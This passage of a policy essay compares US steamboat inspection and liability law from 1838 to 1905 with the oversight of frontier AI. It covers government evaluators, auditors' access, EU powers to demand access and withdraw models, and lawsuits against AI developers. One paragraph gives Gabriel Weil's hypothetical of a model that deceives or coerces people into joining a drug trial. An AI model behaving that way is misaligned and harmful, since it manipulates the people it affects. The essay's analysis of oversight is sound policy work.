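The inspectors had less power between annual inspections. They had to look over boats as they came and went, and they could order repairs at any time. A captain who ignored a repair order became liable for any harm the defect caused to passengers or their baggage, but the act did not clearly stop him from leaving port.

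The inspectors used these powers cautiously at first. In January 1853 Congress let them give a boat 90 more days if its owner was not to blame for a deficiency. That March the *Baltimore Sun* reported what it believed was the first disciplinary decision, made by the Cincinnati board. Two steamers, the *Fall City* and the *Pittsburgh*, had collided in fog, and their pilots had not sounded bells and whistles every two minutes as the new rules required. The board suspended the pilots' licences only briefly because the rules were new, and warned that it would be harsher in future.

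### A board with nine heads

Section 18 of the Act of 1852 created a central regulator, the Board of Supervising Inspectors, although *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* criticises the act for its "lack of a central regulatory body." The board made rules for the whole country. The President appointed its members with the Senate's consent, and other sections required them to keep the local boards' decisions uniform. A system of regional inspectors without this board would have been much closer to the system of 1838.

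The criticism has some merit, however, because the board had no chief and each member ran his own district. In an 1855 report that Voulgaris quotes, a special agent complained to the Treasury Secretary that a body without a head was a monster, and so was "a body with nine heads." He also thought the Secretary had too little power over the board.

That lack of power protected the board from political favours. An inventor named Reeder twice failed to persuade it that his safety guard worked, so he had influential friends get the Treasury Secretary to ask for a report. The board replied in 1858 that the device would not do what Reeder claimed. The board was less independent financially, since it had to ask the Treasury to pay for experiments. One set of tests the Treasury funded showed that supposedly fire-retardant paints were ineffective.

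The same freedom made the board hard to correct, because it judged complaints about its own work. When the Secretary passed on complaints about unequal and lax enforcement and suggested new district boundaries, the board answered in 1860 that it had already investigated the complaints and found them baseless, which may have been true.

In 1871 Congress replaced the earlier law with *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life on board*. The act added a supervising inspector-general to the board. Voulgaris describes a central office in Washington from which the inspector-general managed the regional supervisors. The full board had to examine the work of every supervisor and local board each year and record its judgment. A captain who ignored a repair order while his boat was running faced a $500 penalty, and the government could seize the boat.

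The new act also barred anyone from serving as an inspector if they had money in any steam vessel, belonged to an association of owners, captains, engineers or pilots, or had an interest in a patented device that the law required boats to carry. Mashaw found that William Burnett, the first supervising inspector at Boston, had a patent of this kind, for an improved arrangement of fusible plugs, which the Act of 1852 had made compulsory on high-pressure boilers.

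| Question | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 | Act of 1871 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | District judge, when an owner applied | Judge, collector and supervising inspector, with Treasury approval | The same, but the supervising inspector had to agree |
| Pay | $5 from the owner for each inspection | Salary | Salary |
| Choice of inspector | In practice, the owner | The district's board; no appeal to a kinder district | The same |
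| Access | When the owner called | Yearly, and whenever the boat was in port | The same |
| Power to stop | Weak, since the owner could try someone else | No certificate, no passengers | Extended to nearly all steam vessels; penalty for ignoring repair orders |
| Review | None | Supervising inspector; Treasury could dismiss inspectors | Yearly review by the full board as well |

### Hiring from the trade

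The first supervising inspectors came from the business they regulated. John Shallcross of Louisville was a steamboat captain, and Benjamin Crawford of Pittsburgh was a working engineer who had petitioned Congress for the law. Burnett had been a captain or pilot as well as an inventor. A court had acquitted him of manslaughter in the deaths of 15 passengers, who drowned when the *Swallow* was wrecked in a race on the Hudson in 1845.

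Congress took people with industry experience as inspectors and then tried to remove their reasons to favour the industry. The board rejected the alternative of relying on the industry's own judgment. An association of engineers in Cincinnati suggested that inspectors should grant or refuse licences according to examinations run by the engineers' societies. The board answered that engineers could submit whatever evidence they liked, but that the inspectors had to weigh it themselves and could not delegate that power.

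The pilots may have got around this. Mashaw quotes an account from *Life on the Mississippi* (1883) by Mark Twain, who was a Mississippi pilot before the Civil War. According to Twain, an applicant for a pilot's licence needed the signatures of two licensed pilots. Once the Pilots' Benevolent Association had recruited every pilot on the river, nobody outside it could sign, so the association controlled entry to the trade without any member having to bribe an inspector or become one.

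The Act of 1852 required inspectors to make "diligent inquiry" into an applicant's character and skill, but it did not mention two signatures. If Twain remembered correctly, the signature requirement must have come from a rule or custom of the inspectors, who presumably wanted to hear from people who had seen the applicant steer. This was a sensible way to judge competence, but it also gave the industry control of the evidence.

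It is less clear that passengers suffered. Twain wrote that members used locked boxes to leave one another reports on the changing river channel, and that their boats had fewer accidents as a result. The association kept out competitors and raised pilots' wages, so it may have mostly harmed shipowners and young men who wanted to be pilots. Congress nonetheless barred members of such associations from working as inspectors in an 1871 law.

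### The General Slocum

On 15 June 1904 the excursion steamer *General Slocum* caught fire in New York's East River, and more than 1,000 people died, most of them women and children. Federal inspectors had approved the boat about a month earlier. Voulgaris reports that an investigation ordered by President Theodore Roosevelt concluded that working fire equipment and a trained crew could have prevented the disaster. The fire hose burst when the crew turned on the water, and many of the life preservers had rotted. Roosevelt dismissed the inspectors responsible.

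The federal government paid these inspectors, who had legal authority to examine everything on the boat and to keep it from carrying passengers. They still did not find the rotten hose, which they could have done without rare expertise by running water through it. This kind of independence is therefore not enough for effective regulation.

The failure was in how inspections were reviewed. A refusal would have brought the owner's complaint and perhaps an appeal, but a careless approval attracted no attention until the boat burned. The next year Congress amended the section on annual inspections with *An Act To amend sections forty-four hundred and seventeen* (1905), which again told local inspectors to examine each hull "carefully." The law had included that word since 1852, so the *General Slocum*'s inspectors were already required to be careful.

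Repeating a few inspections at random is a better way to find careless inspectors. Suppose a supervisor re-examines one boat in 20, and an inspector has passed 20 boats without testing their hoses. The chance that the supervisor catches at least one of them is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64

This assumes that a second look always reveals the fault. It costs only a twentieth as much as inspecting every boat twice, and an inspector who knows about it has a reason to test the hoses himself. The supervising inspectors had been authorized to revisit boats since 1852.

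### A city that relied on its own engineers

Missouri law requires a state inspector or an insurance company to inspect high-pressure boilers regularly, but in 2017 St. Louis was exempt. The city instead required each company to have a licensed engineer on site while a boiler was running. That April, an explosion at the Loy-Lange Box Company threw a vessel the size of a van through the roof of another business. Insurance Journal reported three deaths that week, including one of Loy-Lange's three engineers, and a fourth person died later.

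The mayor's spokeswoman defended the city's system by saying that an engineer on site inspects a boiler constantly, while a state inspector comes once a year. David Douin, who headed the national association of boiler inspectors, replied that an employee cannot be objective, because his boss may ask him to put off a repair until the day's production is finished.

Both had a point, since the engineers had far better access than any visitor and were probably competent to run the machine, but depended on the company for their pay. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, later traced the explosion to corroded steel in a pressure vessel connected to the boiler. A repair in 2012 had left some of the thinned metal in place. Staff noticed a leak a few days before the explosion, and the company restarted the system without repairing it.

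One explosion cannot show that the city's system was more dangerous overall, and an annual inspection might have missed the corrosion. But elsewhere in Missouri, state inspectors typically found about 2,000 boilers and pressure vessels in dangerous condition each year, compared with more than 20,000 certificates issued. Owners and their staff had presumably missed the faults or left them unrepaired.

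### Who examines frontier models

The same six questions apply to the people who examine AI models. Britain, the US and the EU have each set up a specialist office for this work. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the government's science and technology department. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also founded in 2023 under another name, is part of the Commerce Department. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. Developers also hire or invite outside evaluators and have their own review bodies.

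| Examiner | Who appoints and pays | Who decides that an examination happens | Access to unreleased models and records | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Institute and developer, by agreement | What the developer agrees to give | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US government | Center and developer, by agreement | What the developer agrees to give | None |
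| EU AI Office | European Commission | The Commission | Legal power to demand documents and access to a model | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| Outside evaluators | The developer selects them; it or a donor pays | The developer | What the contract allows | None |
| Internal review | The developer | The developer | Potentially everything | Yes, if the company has granted it |

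Staff at the British and American offices receive public salaries, as the inspectors of 1852 did, so a developer can't threaten their income. But a developer can refuse them access to its models. The American center signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, covering access to major new models before and after release. An office that depends on such agreements has to consider how a critical report might affect the next one. The center needs no permission to test models that anyone can download, and in 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

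An inspector that is independent of companies can still be subject to politicians. When the Commerce Secretary renamed the American center in June 2025, he also told it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. The center therefore has to look for dangers in American models while helping the companies that make them. The steamboat board had no duty to promote steamboats, and the Treasury Secretary could not change its purpose by announcement.

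Outside evaluators are in much the same position as the inspectors of 1838. The developer chooses them, sets the terms and can try someone else next time. Their position is weaker in one respect, because no judge appoints them. METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, deals with the pay problem by not charging developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. It still needs the developer's consent. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information, which let the evaluators learn more than usual about the model.

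Access also includes time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with months previously. An evaluator who runs out of time may report finding no dangerous ability, and readers may take this as stronger evidence than it is.

Like the engineers in St. Louis, internal reviewers have the best access and usually the most knowledge, but they work for the company they review. A company can reduce this conflict of interest by giving the final decision to someone whose income does not depend on the release. In October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate structure, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee of its nonprofit board could halt a release. The committee's chairman was not to sit on the for-profit company's board. This power is real, but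 outsiders cannot easily tell how often the committee has considered using it.

### Levels of assurance

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing* deals mainly with access, and grades audits by how much the auditors must take on trust. At the first of its four levels, they examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. This is close to the best current practice. At the second, they look more widely at the organisation and see more non-public material. At the third, they rely still less on the company's word. At the fourth, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Audits at this level could support an international treaty.

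Brundage and colleagues want the first level to become the baseline for frontier developers generally, and the second to be a near-term goal for the most advanced. A published level would help readers tell a two-week test from a thorough investigation, since the word "audited" can describe either. The 1838 certificate likewise looked the same whether the inspector had spent a day in the boiler room or stayed on the wharf.

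The proposal also recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, that staff wait before moving between developers and auditors, and that standard terms make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Congress went further against such shopping in 1852 by making one district's refusal binding on the others. An equivalent for AI would need a shared register in which auditors recorded every engagement, including those the developer ended early. Without one, a developer could drop a critical auditor and publish only the next auditor's report.

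Even the fourth level would not give auditors power over a release. If they knew everything about a dangerous model, they could still only write a report for someone else to act on.

### Who can demand access and stop a release

Of the three government offices, only the EU's has a legal right to examine a model against the developer's wishes. The Commission normally begins by asking for documents. If these are insufficient, or if the scientific panel that advises it warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can demand access through the developer's ordinary software interface or by other means, including access to the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

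If the Commission then finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. These powers cover only the EU market, so a company could keep a model out of the EU and sell it elsewhere.

The EU's code of practice also requires companies that sign its safety chapter to bring in outside evaluators. The company chooses the evaluators, and it can skip outside evaluation if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed, or if the company has searched and found nobody qualified.

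California's law, SB 53, asks large developers to report how far they used outside evaluators, and they may truthfully report that they used none. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly outside audit. California's attorney general can take a developer to court for breaking the current law, and New York's can do the same once the RAISE Act takes effect. But neither act creates inspectors with a right to test models, and no American law requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model.

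In 1853 a passenger steamer could not legally carry passengers until the inspectors had approved it. A frontier model can go on sale unless someone acts to prevent it, even in the EU. This difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. A steamer stayed at the wharf while its owner and an inspector argued about the boiler, but people can keep using a model already on the market while the Commission and the developer argue about it. If the developer has let people download the model, a recall cannot retrieve those copies.

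Refusing by default can also do harm, because a slow or timid inspector can keep a safe and useful machine idle. This mistake is much less visible than an explosion. The 1852 act limited this harm with written reasons, appeals and, in its first months, the 90-day allowance. A government that wanted to license frontier models would need similar protections and enough staff to decide quickly.

Power over release would also leave out models that a developer uses only internally. SB 53 requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but this requirement does not let officials investigate the risk themselves.

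### Whether outsiders know enough

Developers can fairly object that outsiders understand frontier models less well than the people who built them. Developers know how they trained their models, have the computing power to run large experiments, and can pay salaries that no government will match. An inspector who understands too little might approve a dangerous model, block a harmless one, or demand tests that use up the time of the people best able to make models safer.

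The objection is strongest for the hardest work, such as inventing a test for a danger nobody has seen before. It is weaker for much of what an inspector would do, which takes access and care more than brilliance. For example, an inspector would check that the model on sale is the one the company tested, that the safeguards in its report are switched on, and that staff did not leave out a bad result. The *General Slocum*'s inspectors failed at a check of this kind.

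Outsiders know more than the developer about some dangers. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, to assess what its models could reveal about building one. Few people at an AI company could judge this, and officials could not legally tell them everything they needed to know.

Governments can also hire people from the industry, as Congress expected the steamboat service to do. Britain's institute has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The rules of 1871 suggest that an examiner should hold no shares in any developer, including those he doesn't personally examine. Giving up shares is a much larger sacrifice for an AI researcher with valuable stock than it was for a steamboat captain with a share in one boat. If the government also pays badly, as it did in the ports where an inspector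 earned $300, it may get examiners who are independent mainly because no developer wants to hire them.

Inspectors lack knowledge partly because they lack access. The steamboat inspectors learned from thousands of boilers and from the wreckage of those that exploded. An evaluator who sees one model for two weeks, under a contract that limits what he may ask, has little chance to learn this way. If developers cite his inexperience as a reason to deny him access, they also prevent him from gaining experience.

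## Lawsuits and prosecutions

Liability requires less of the government than inspection does, because an inspector has to judge a machine before it fails and often knows less about it than the owner. Under liability, the owner decides how safe to make the boiler, and if it bursts, a court makes him pay for the harm or sends someone to prison. That threat should make him careful. Congress relied heavily on it in 1838. Ten years later, according to Mashaw, Edmund Burke thought the law had failed, but he still preferred stronger liability to more safety rules, except for licensing engineers.

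### How the threat of a lawsuit could prevent an explosion

The economist Shavell (2008), in *Liability for accidents*, sets out the standard theory. An owner spends an amount *x* on precautions each year. The chance of an explosion, *p(x)*, falls as he spends more, and an explosion does harm worth *h*. The expected cost to the owner and everyone else together is

*x* + *p(x)* × *h*

The best level of precaution minimizes the sum of what precautions cost and the harm still expected from explosions. Suppose an explosion would do $200,000 of harm. A pump that costs $500 a year and cuts the yearly chance of an explosion from 2 percent to 1 percent is worth having, because it prevents $2,000 of expected harm a year. Further equipment that costs $3,000 a year and cuts the chance to half a percent is not worth buying, because it prevents only another $1,000 a year.

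An owner who had to pay for all the harm would make this calculation out of self-interest. Courts can use several rules to decide whether he pays, and the rules differ most when nobody can find out what happened.

| Rule | What decides the case | Who wins if the evidence is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whether the victim can prove that the owner was careless | Owner |
| Presumption of negligence | Whether the owner can prove that he was careful | Victim |
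| Strict liability | Whether the owner's boiler caused the harm | Victim |

In Shavell's model, negligence and strict liability lead to the same amount of care. Under strict liability, the owner pays for both precautions and explosions, so he minimises the total cost. Under negligence, he takes just enough care to satisfy the court, because that is cheaper than paying damages. But an owner who meets the standard pays nothing for the explosions that still happen, so he has no reason to run fewer trips. He also has no reason to look for safer designs, since a court can rarely say how much research he should have done.

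To decide a negligence claim, a court also has to know how much care was reasonable, and it can't rely only on what everyone else does. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one at the time, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it.

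The theory assumes that victims sue and that owners can pay. In an earlier paper, Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and regulation:

- *Knowledge*: liability works better if the owner understands the risk better than the government does.
- *Ability to pay*: it works worse if the harm could exceed what the owner has.
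- *Chance of a suit*: it works worse if victims may never sue, for example because they cannot tell who hurt them.
- *Administrative cost*: courts cost money only after an accident, while inspectors cost money every year.

Lawsuits are expensive despite this last consideration. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system uses up a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

### The threat of 1838

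The Act of 1838 made it manslaughter for anyone employed on a steamboat to cause a death by "misconduct, negligence, or inattention," with up to ten years' hard labour. In civil suits, a burst boiler counted as evidence of negligence until the owner proved otherwise. An owner who failed to hire enough skilled engineers was also responsible for passengers' property damaged in an explosion. To encourage enforcement, Congress offered informers half of the fines.

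Burke counted only 18 federal prosecutions under the act in its first ten years. Nine ended in conviction, eight ended in acquittal or dismissal, and one was undecided when he reported. Six of the nine people convicted had their penalties reduced or cancelled, leaving three who suffered the full penalty. By Denault's figures, about 99 explosions killed nearly 800 people on the western rivers alone in the same decade.

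According to Burke, juries would not convict captains or engineers of manslaughter for what was at most ordinary carelessness. His figures only partly support this, because more than half of the decided cases ended in conviction. Some of those convictions may have been in minor cases about fines, and prosecutors may have avoided cases they expected to lose. Either way, the small number of prosecutions weakened the threat of punishment more than the acquittals did.

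### The trial of an engineer

The prosecution of one steamboat engineer suggests why there were so few such cases. The *Virginia* exploded at a landing on the Ohio River in March 1849, killing several of the roughly 40 people aboard. Its engineer, John Taylor, went on trial two years later in the federal circuit court in Ohio, in *United States v. Taylor*.

The only witness who had been on the boat was the pilot, Robert Boals, who was in command because the captain had gone ashore. About an hour before the explosion, Boals had gone below for a drink and seen Taylor sitting between the engines, reading a pamphlet. Boals remarked that the boat was going faster than usual. He did not know how much water was in the boilers.

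The prosecution also had evidence that a three-pound wrench hung from the lever of the safety valve. This looked bad, but it made little difference. The lever was about 33 inches long and the valve sat 4 inches from the hinge, so the wrench added about 25 pounds of force to a valve of 9.6 square inches:

3 × 33 ÷ 4 ÷ 9.6 ≈ 2.6 pounds per square inch

The normal weight kept the valve closed until the pressure reached 127 pounds, and the wrench raised that limit to about 130. By Fairbairn's figures for riveted seams, a sound boiler of that size should have held almost 400.

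Low water was a more likely cause, and one witness said so. The defence suggested that the boat, which was narrow and top-heavy, might have tilted at the landing so that the water ran to one side of the boilers. It also cited an engineer who had examined the fragments and thought some of the iron was defective. Witnesses described Taylor as careful and sober.

Justice John McLean told the jury that ignorance was no excuse for an engineer. He added that water striking red-hot iron turns at once into gas and generally causes an explosion, which is close to the flashing theory that the Franklin Institute had refuted 15 years earlier. The jury acquitted Taylor. The prosecutor, Samson Mason, had complained that such cases depended on the people aboard, and that explosions usually killed them.

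The threat of prison may also have done little to prevent explosions. Engineers worked close to the boilers, so they already risked being scalded to death if they were careless. Owners decided how many engineers to hire and whether to buy a better pump, but the manslaughter section applied to owners only if they worked on the boat.

Congress later extended that section to owners and inspectors, and it is still in force. After the *General Slocum* fire of 1904, a grand jury indicted the captain, William Van Schaick, along with the steamboat company's officers and two inspectors, but only Van Schaick went to prison. In 2023 a California jury convicted the captain of the dive boat *Conception*, on which 34 people had died in a fire. Juries sometimes convict, but usually they convict the person who was on board.

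### Why so few victims sued

The presumption of negligence should have made civil suits much easier to win than prosecutions. In *New World v. King* (1854), the U.S. Supreme Court held that owners were responsible for an escape of steam unless they proved that nobody had been negligent. A Louisiana court applied the same rule in *Porée v. Cannon* (1859), where engineers who examined the boiler fragments blamed low water.

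*Bradley v. Northern Transportation Co.* concerned the death of a ship's cook named Murphy. The trial judge had told the jury that Murphy's side had to prove its case by the greater weight of evidence. The Ohio Supreme Court ordered a new trial because, under the act of Congress, Murphy's side would win even if the evidence were evenly balanced.

Murphy's widow and children could benefit only because Ohio had passed a law in 1851 that allowed suits over deaths. Without such a law, an owner might owe thousands of dollars to a passenger who survived with burns and nothing to the family of one who died, so liability was a poor deterrent to fatal explosions. Burke wanted to give heirs everywhere the right to sue.

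Few people sued. Langlois and colleagues attribute this partly to attitudes towards lawsuits at the time and partly to the poverty of steamboat owners, since a victim gains little by winning against someone who cannot pay.

Burke's informants made the opposite complaint, that the presumption was too harsh. An owner whose engineer was dead and whose boiler was at the bottom of the river had little chance of proving that everyone had been careful, so in practice he faced something close to strict liability. This had supposedly driven "many worthy and enterprizing" owners out of the business and left it to less responsible people.

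Both complaints can be true. If few victims sue, the law may have little effect on most owners, but one lawsuit can still ruin a rich owner, while a poor one has much less to lose. A harsher rule could therefore shift the trade towards owners it cannot deter. However, Burke was repeating other people's opinions, and travel on the western rivers more than doubled between 1838 and 1848, so the law did not frighten owners away in general.

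### An owner with little to lose

Economists call someone judgment-proof if he is too poor to pay the damages a court could award. Suppose an owner is worth $20,000, and his boat has a 1 percent chance each year of an explosion that would do $200,000 of harm. The expected harm is

0.01 × $200,000 = $2,000 a year

A precaution that removed the danger for $1,000 a year would be a bargain for everyone together. But the owner can lose only what he has, so he expects to pay

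0.01 × $20,000 = $200 a year

He declines the precaution. If only one explosion in five led to a successful suit, his expected payment would drop to $40.

Shavell's usual remedy when injurers often escape suits is to raise the damages. If only one in five injurers has to pay, courts can award five times the harm, which restores the right incentive on average. Raising damages does nothing here, because an owner who cannot pay $200,000 cannot pay $1 million either.

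Liability deters the owner even less if the boat is all he owns. An explosion that destroys it costs him $20,000 whether or not anyone sues, which gives him some reason to be careful. But it also leaves nothing for a court to take, so the threat of a lawsuit gives him no further reason.

Partnerships could help victims collect damages. If five partners each have $20,000 and each is responsible for the firm's debts, victims can collect up to $100,000. But if Langlois and colleagues are right that boats with many owners were supervised less well, partnerships also made accidents more likely. Limited liability would prevent victims from collecting from the owners' personal wealth. Burke proposed making shareholders in steamboat companies personally liable for damages. He also counted on insurers, although they had stopped covering boiler explosions by 1842.

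Shavell lists other remedies. A government can require a minimum amount of assets, make a richer party pay for a poorer one's accidents, use criminal penalties, or regulate safety directly. The Act of 1852 regulated safety directly, and its requirements applied regardless of the owner's wealth.

### Whether Congress traded liability for inspection

According to Langlois and colleagues, owners persuaded Congress to remove the presumption of negligence in 1852. If so, the law looks like a bargain in which owners accepted inspectors in return for easier treatment in court.

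The Act of 1852 contains no such bargain. It never mentions the presumption, and it repeals only the parts of earlier laws that it suspends or that conflict with it. The Louisiana court in *Porée* wrote that the Act of 1838 "was in force" at the time of the accident, which may mean the court thought the presumption had since lapsed. But a federal court still treated an explosion as evidence of negligence in *Posey v. Scoville and others* (1881). Owners may have asked Congress to drop the presumption, and some may have believed it did, but courts kept using it.

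Congress also created new liabilities in the 1852 act. The captain, the owner and the boat itself were liable for passengers' injuries that resulted from breaking its rules or from a known defect in the hull or machinery. Passengers could sue a careless engineer or pilot personally. If the pilot or engineer on a river steamer warned that it was unsafe to go on and the captain went on anyway, the captain and owner were strictly liable for any resulting harm to passengers, and "no degree of care or diligence" could excuse them.

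The new crimes were narrower than manslaughter and should have been easier to prove, because a prosecutor no longer had to persuade a jury that conduct such as reading a pamphlet amounted to manslaughter. Anyone who deliberately overloaded a safety valve faced a $200 fine and up to 18 months in prison, whether or not the boiler burst. Letting the water fall to less than three inches above the flues brought a $100 fine, and if an explosion followed, the offender could go to prison for 6 to 18 months.

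Inspection rules also helped victims in court. In *Posey*, the owners of the *Bonnie Lee* had replaced a burnt plate in its boiler without the retest the law required. The court counted this as negligence, so the victim did not need an expert to argue about how careful a reasonable owner would have been.

Part of the 1852 liability section survives in *Title 46, §30102* of the U.S. Code. American shipowners can often limit what they owe after an accident, but not when a passenger's injury results from a known defect in the steam machinery or a breach of certain safety rules.

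Liability, at least in the weak form it took on the rivers, was therefore not enough to make regulation effective under the Act of 1838. Explosions fell sharply after Congress changed the inspections but left much of the law on damages the same. The steamboat record cannot show whether liability was necessary, because it remained in place throughout. New Zealand is a better test, because since 1974 it has barred most lawsuits over accidental injuries and paid victims from a public fund. Road deaths there fell from 843 in 1973 to about 290 in 2024, despite a much larger population. Safer imported cars explain some of this, and New Zealand still prosecutes dangerous drivers, but the country did not need damages suits to make its roads much safer.

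### Lawsuits against AI developers

In the United States, people who blame an AI system for an injury mostly have to rely on ordinary state law on negligence and defective products. Megan Garcia did so in October 2024, when she sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle.

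The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. Seven more suits followed in November over suicides and delusions that the plaintiffs attributed to ChatGPT. None of these cases had reached a verdict by the end of 2025.

The evidence in such cases is nearly the reverse of the evidence in Taylor's trial, where the cause of the passengers' deaths was clear but nobody could say how much water was in the *Virginia*'s boilers. A court can read exactly what ChatGPT wrote to Raine because his parents found the conversations on his phone. It is harder to establish whether he would have died without the chatbot.

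A court also has to decide what a careful developer would have done. Kierans and colleagues argue that judges can already use voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as evidence of reasonable practice. A developer's own safety framework could also serve as evidence. This gives companies with good practices a reason to document them, but it also rewards vague promises, as SB 53 does.

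Legislators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let victims sue developers for defective designs and missing warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced that June, would protect developers from many suits over mistakes made when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish certain technical information. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from escaping liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

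### The new European rules

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025. The EU did adopt a broader law, the new Product Liability Directive, which counts software, including AI systems, as a product. EU countries have to apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

A victim has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was negligent. Proving a defect in an AI model could be very hard, so the directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. Courts can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. Congress used a presumption for a similar reason in 1838, because victims could not see inside the boiler, but it applied the presumption to every explosion.

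The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It excludes purely financial losses and free software supplied outside any business. In most countries a manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence might help a frontier developer, since researchers still cannot explain much of what its models do. It also gives companies less reason to look for dangers that science has not yet found.

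### Everyday harms and catastrophes

Shavell's four considerations give quite different answers for an ordinary injury and for a disaster that kills thousands of people.

| Consideration | Everyday harm, such as dangerous medical advice | Catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The developer usually knows most about its product | Nobody knows the risk well; governments know more about some weapons |
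| Ability to pay | Large developers can pay; small companies may not be able to | No developer could pay in full |
| Chance of a suit | Good for a serious injury, poor for many small losses | Uncertain, since a criminal may have used the model and victims may not know which one |
| Administrative cost | High for each case | Small compared with the harm; there are also few developers to inspect |

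Lawsuits work best for serious everyday injuries. A regulator could not foresee every bad conversation that millions of users might have with a chatbot, but a family knows when something has gone wrong and has a strong reason to sue. Individual lawsuits don't work for small losses, because nobody will spend $50,000 on a lawyer to recover $200. A class action, which combines many claims, can solve this if the claims are similar enough. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action over pirated books.

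In a catastrophe, even a large AI developer could, like the poor steamboat owner, cause more harm than it could pay for. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $50 million, because it can lose no more than it is worth. It would therefore turn down a precaution that removed the danger for $200 million a year. A company worth ten times as much would accept that precaution but refuse one that cost $600 million a year, even though that is still well below the expected harm.

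A developer may also escape liability when someone else misuses its model. If a terrorist used a model to design a virus, a court might decide that the terrorist alone caused the harm. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators who fail to take adequate security measures remain liable for harm by third parties, and they want AI companies to bear similar responsibility for misuse. This would give developers a reason to guard their models against theft, but it would not enable a company to pay for the damage from an epidemic.

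The case for relying on regulation is therefore much stronger for catastrophes than for everyday harms, even though regulators also know little about the risk. A rule can require a company to spend $200 million on a precaution even if the company could never pay for the disaster.

### Shielding audited developers

Some proposals would reward developers for accepting outside oversight by protecting them from lawsuits. Under an early version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, the state would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained protection in suits over injuries and property damage. The bill stalled in committee that year.

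The attraction is that developers might invite auditors in, which no American law requires. A company that meets a published standard would also know its legal position, without having to guess what a jury might think years later. Shavell notes that when courts make mistakes about care, companies may take excessive precautions to avoid being wrongly blamed. An AI developer might, for example, withhold a useful medical tool.

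The shield's effect on victims depends on its form. Complete immunity would leave them with nothing if the auditor had missed the danger. A presumption that the developer was careful would still let them sue, but they would have to overcome it with evidence that the company mostly holds. Such a presumption would reverse the steamboat rule of 1838. Congress gave inspected steamboats no shield in 1852, and an owner with a valid certificate still had to pay if he knew of a defect.

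Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) gives a reason to keep both liability and regulation. In his model, regulation falls short because the regulator does not know enough about each risk, and liability falls short because some injurers escape suits or cannot pay. Using both is generally better than using either alone. A broad liability shield would remove liability for the very dangers that an auditor knows too little about. A narrower shield could cover only the dangers that the auditor had tested for, and only if the developer had disclosed everything it knew about them.

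### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil points out that nobody can collect damages after a disaster that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts. He proposes collecting those damages earlier, when the same kind of failure causes a smaller accident. One of his examples is a model that runs a drug trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part when it cannot find enough volunteers. The harm is modest, but a more capable model with the same fault could do far worse.

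Courts would add punitive damages, a payment beyond the victim's own loss, to reflect the catastrophe that might have happened. In simplified form,

punitive damages = expected catastrophic harm ÷ chance of a smaller accident that leads to a successful suit

Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $100 million. If there is also a 10 percent chance of a smaller accident that leads to a successful suit, the award in that suit should be $1 billion. The developer would then expect to pay 10 percent of $1 billion, or $100 million, and so would spend up to that amount to remove the danger. A large developer can pay $1 billion, but not $1 trillion.

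The calculation depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in a million, the right award would be $10 million. Experts disagree by more than that, and a jury would have no good way to choose between them. Weil's supporters can reply that current law also relies on an estimate, since a court that ignores the catastrophe in effect treats its probability as zero. A rough estimate could well be more accurate than zero, but a developer might be unable to plan for awards that varied a hundredfold.

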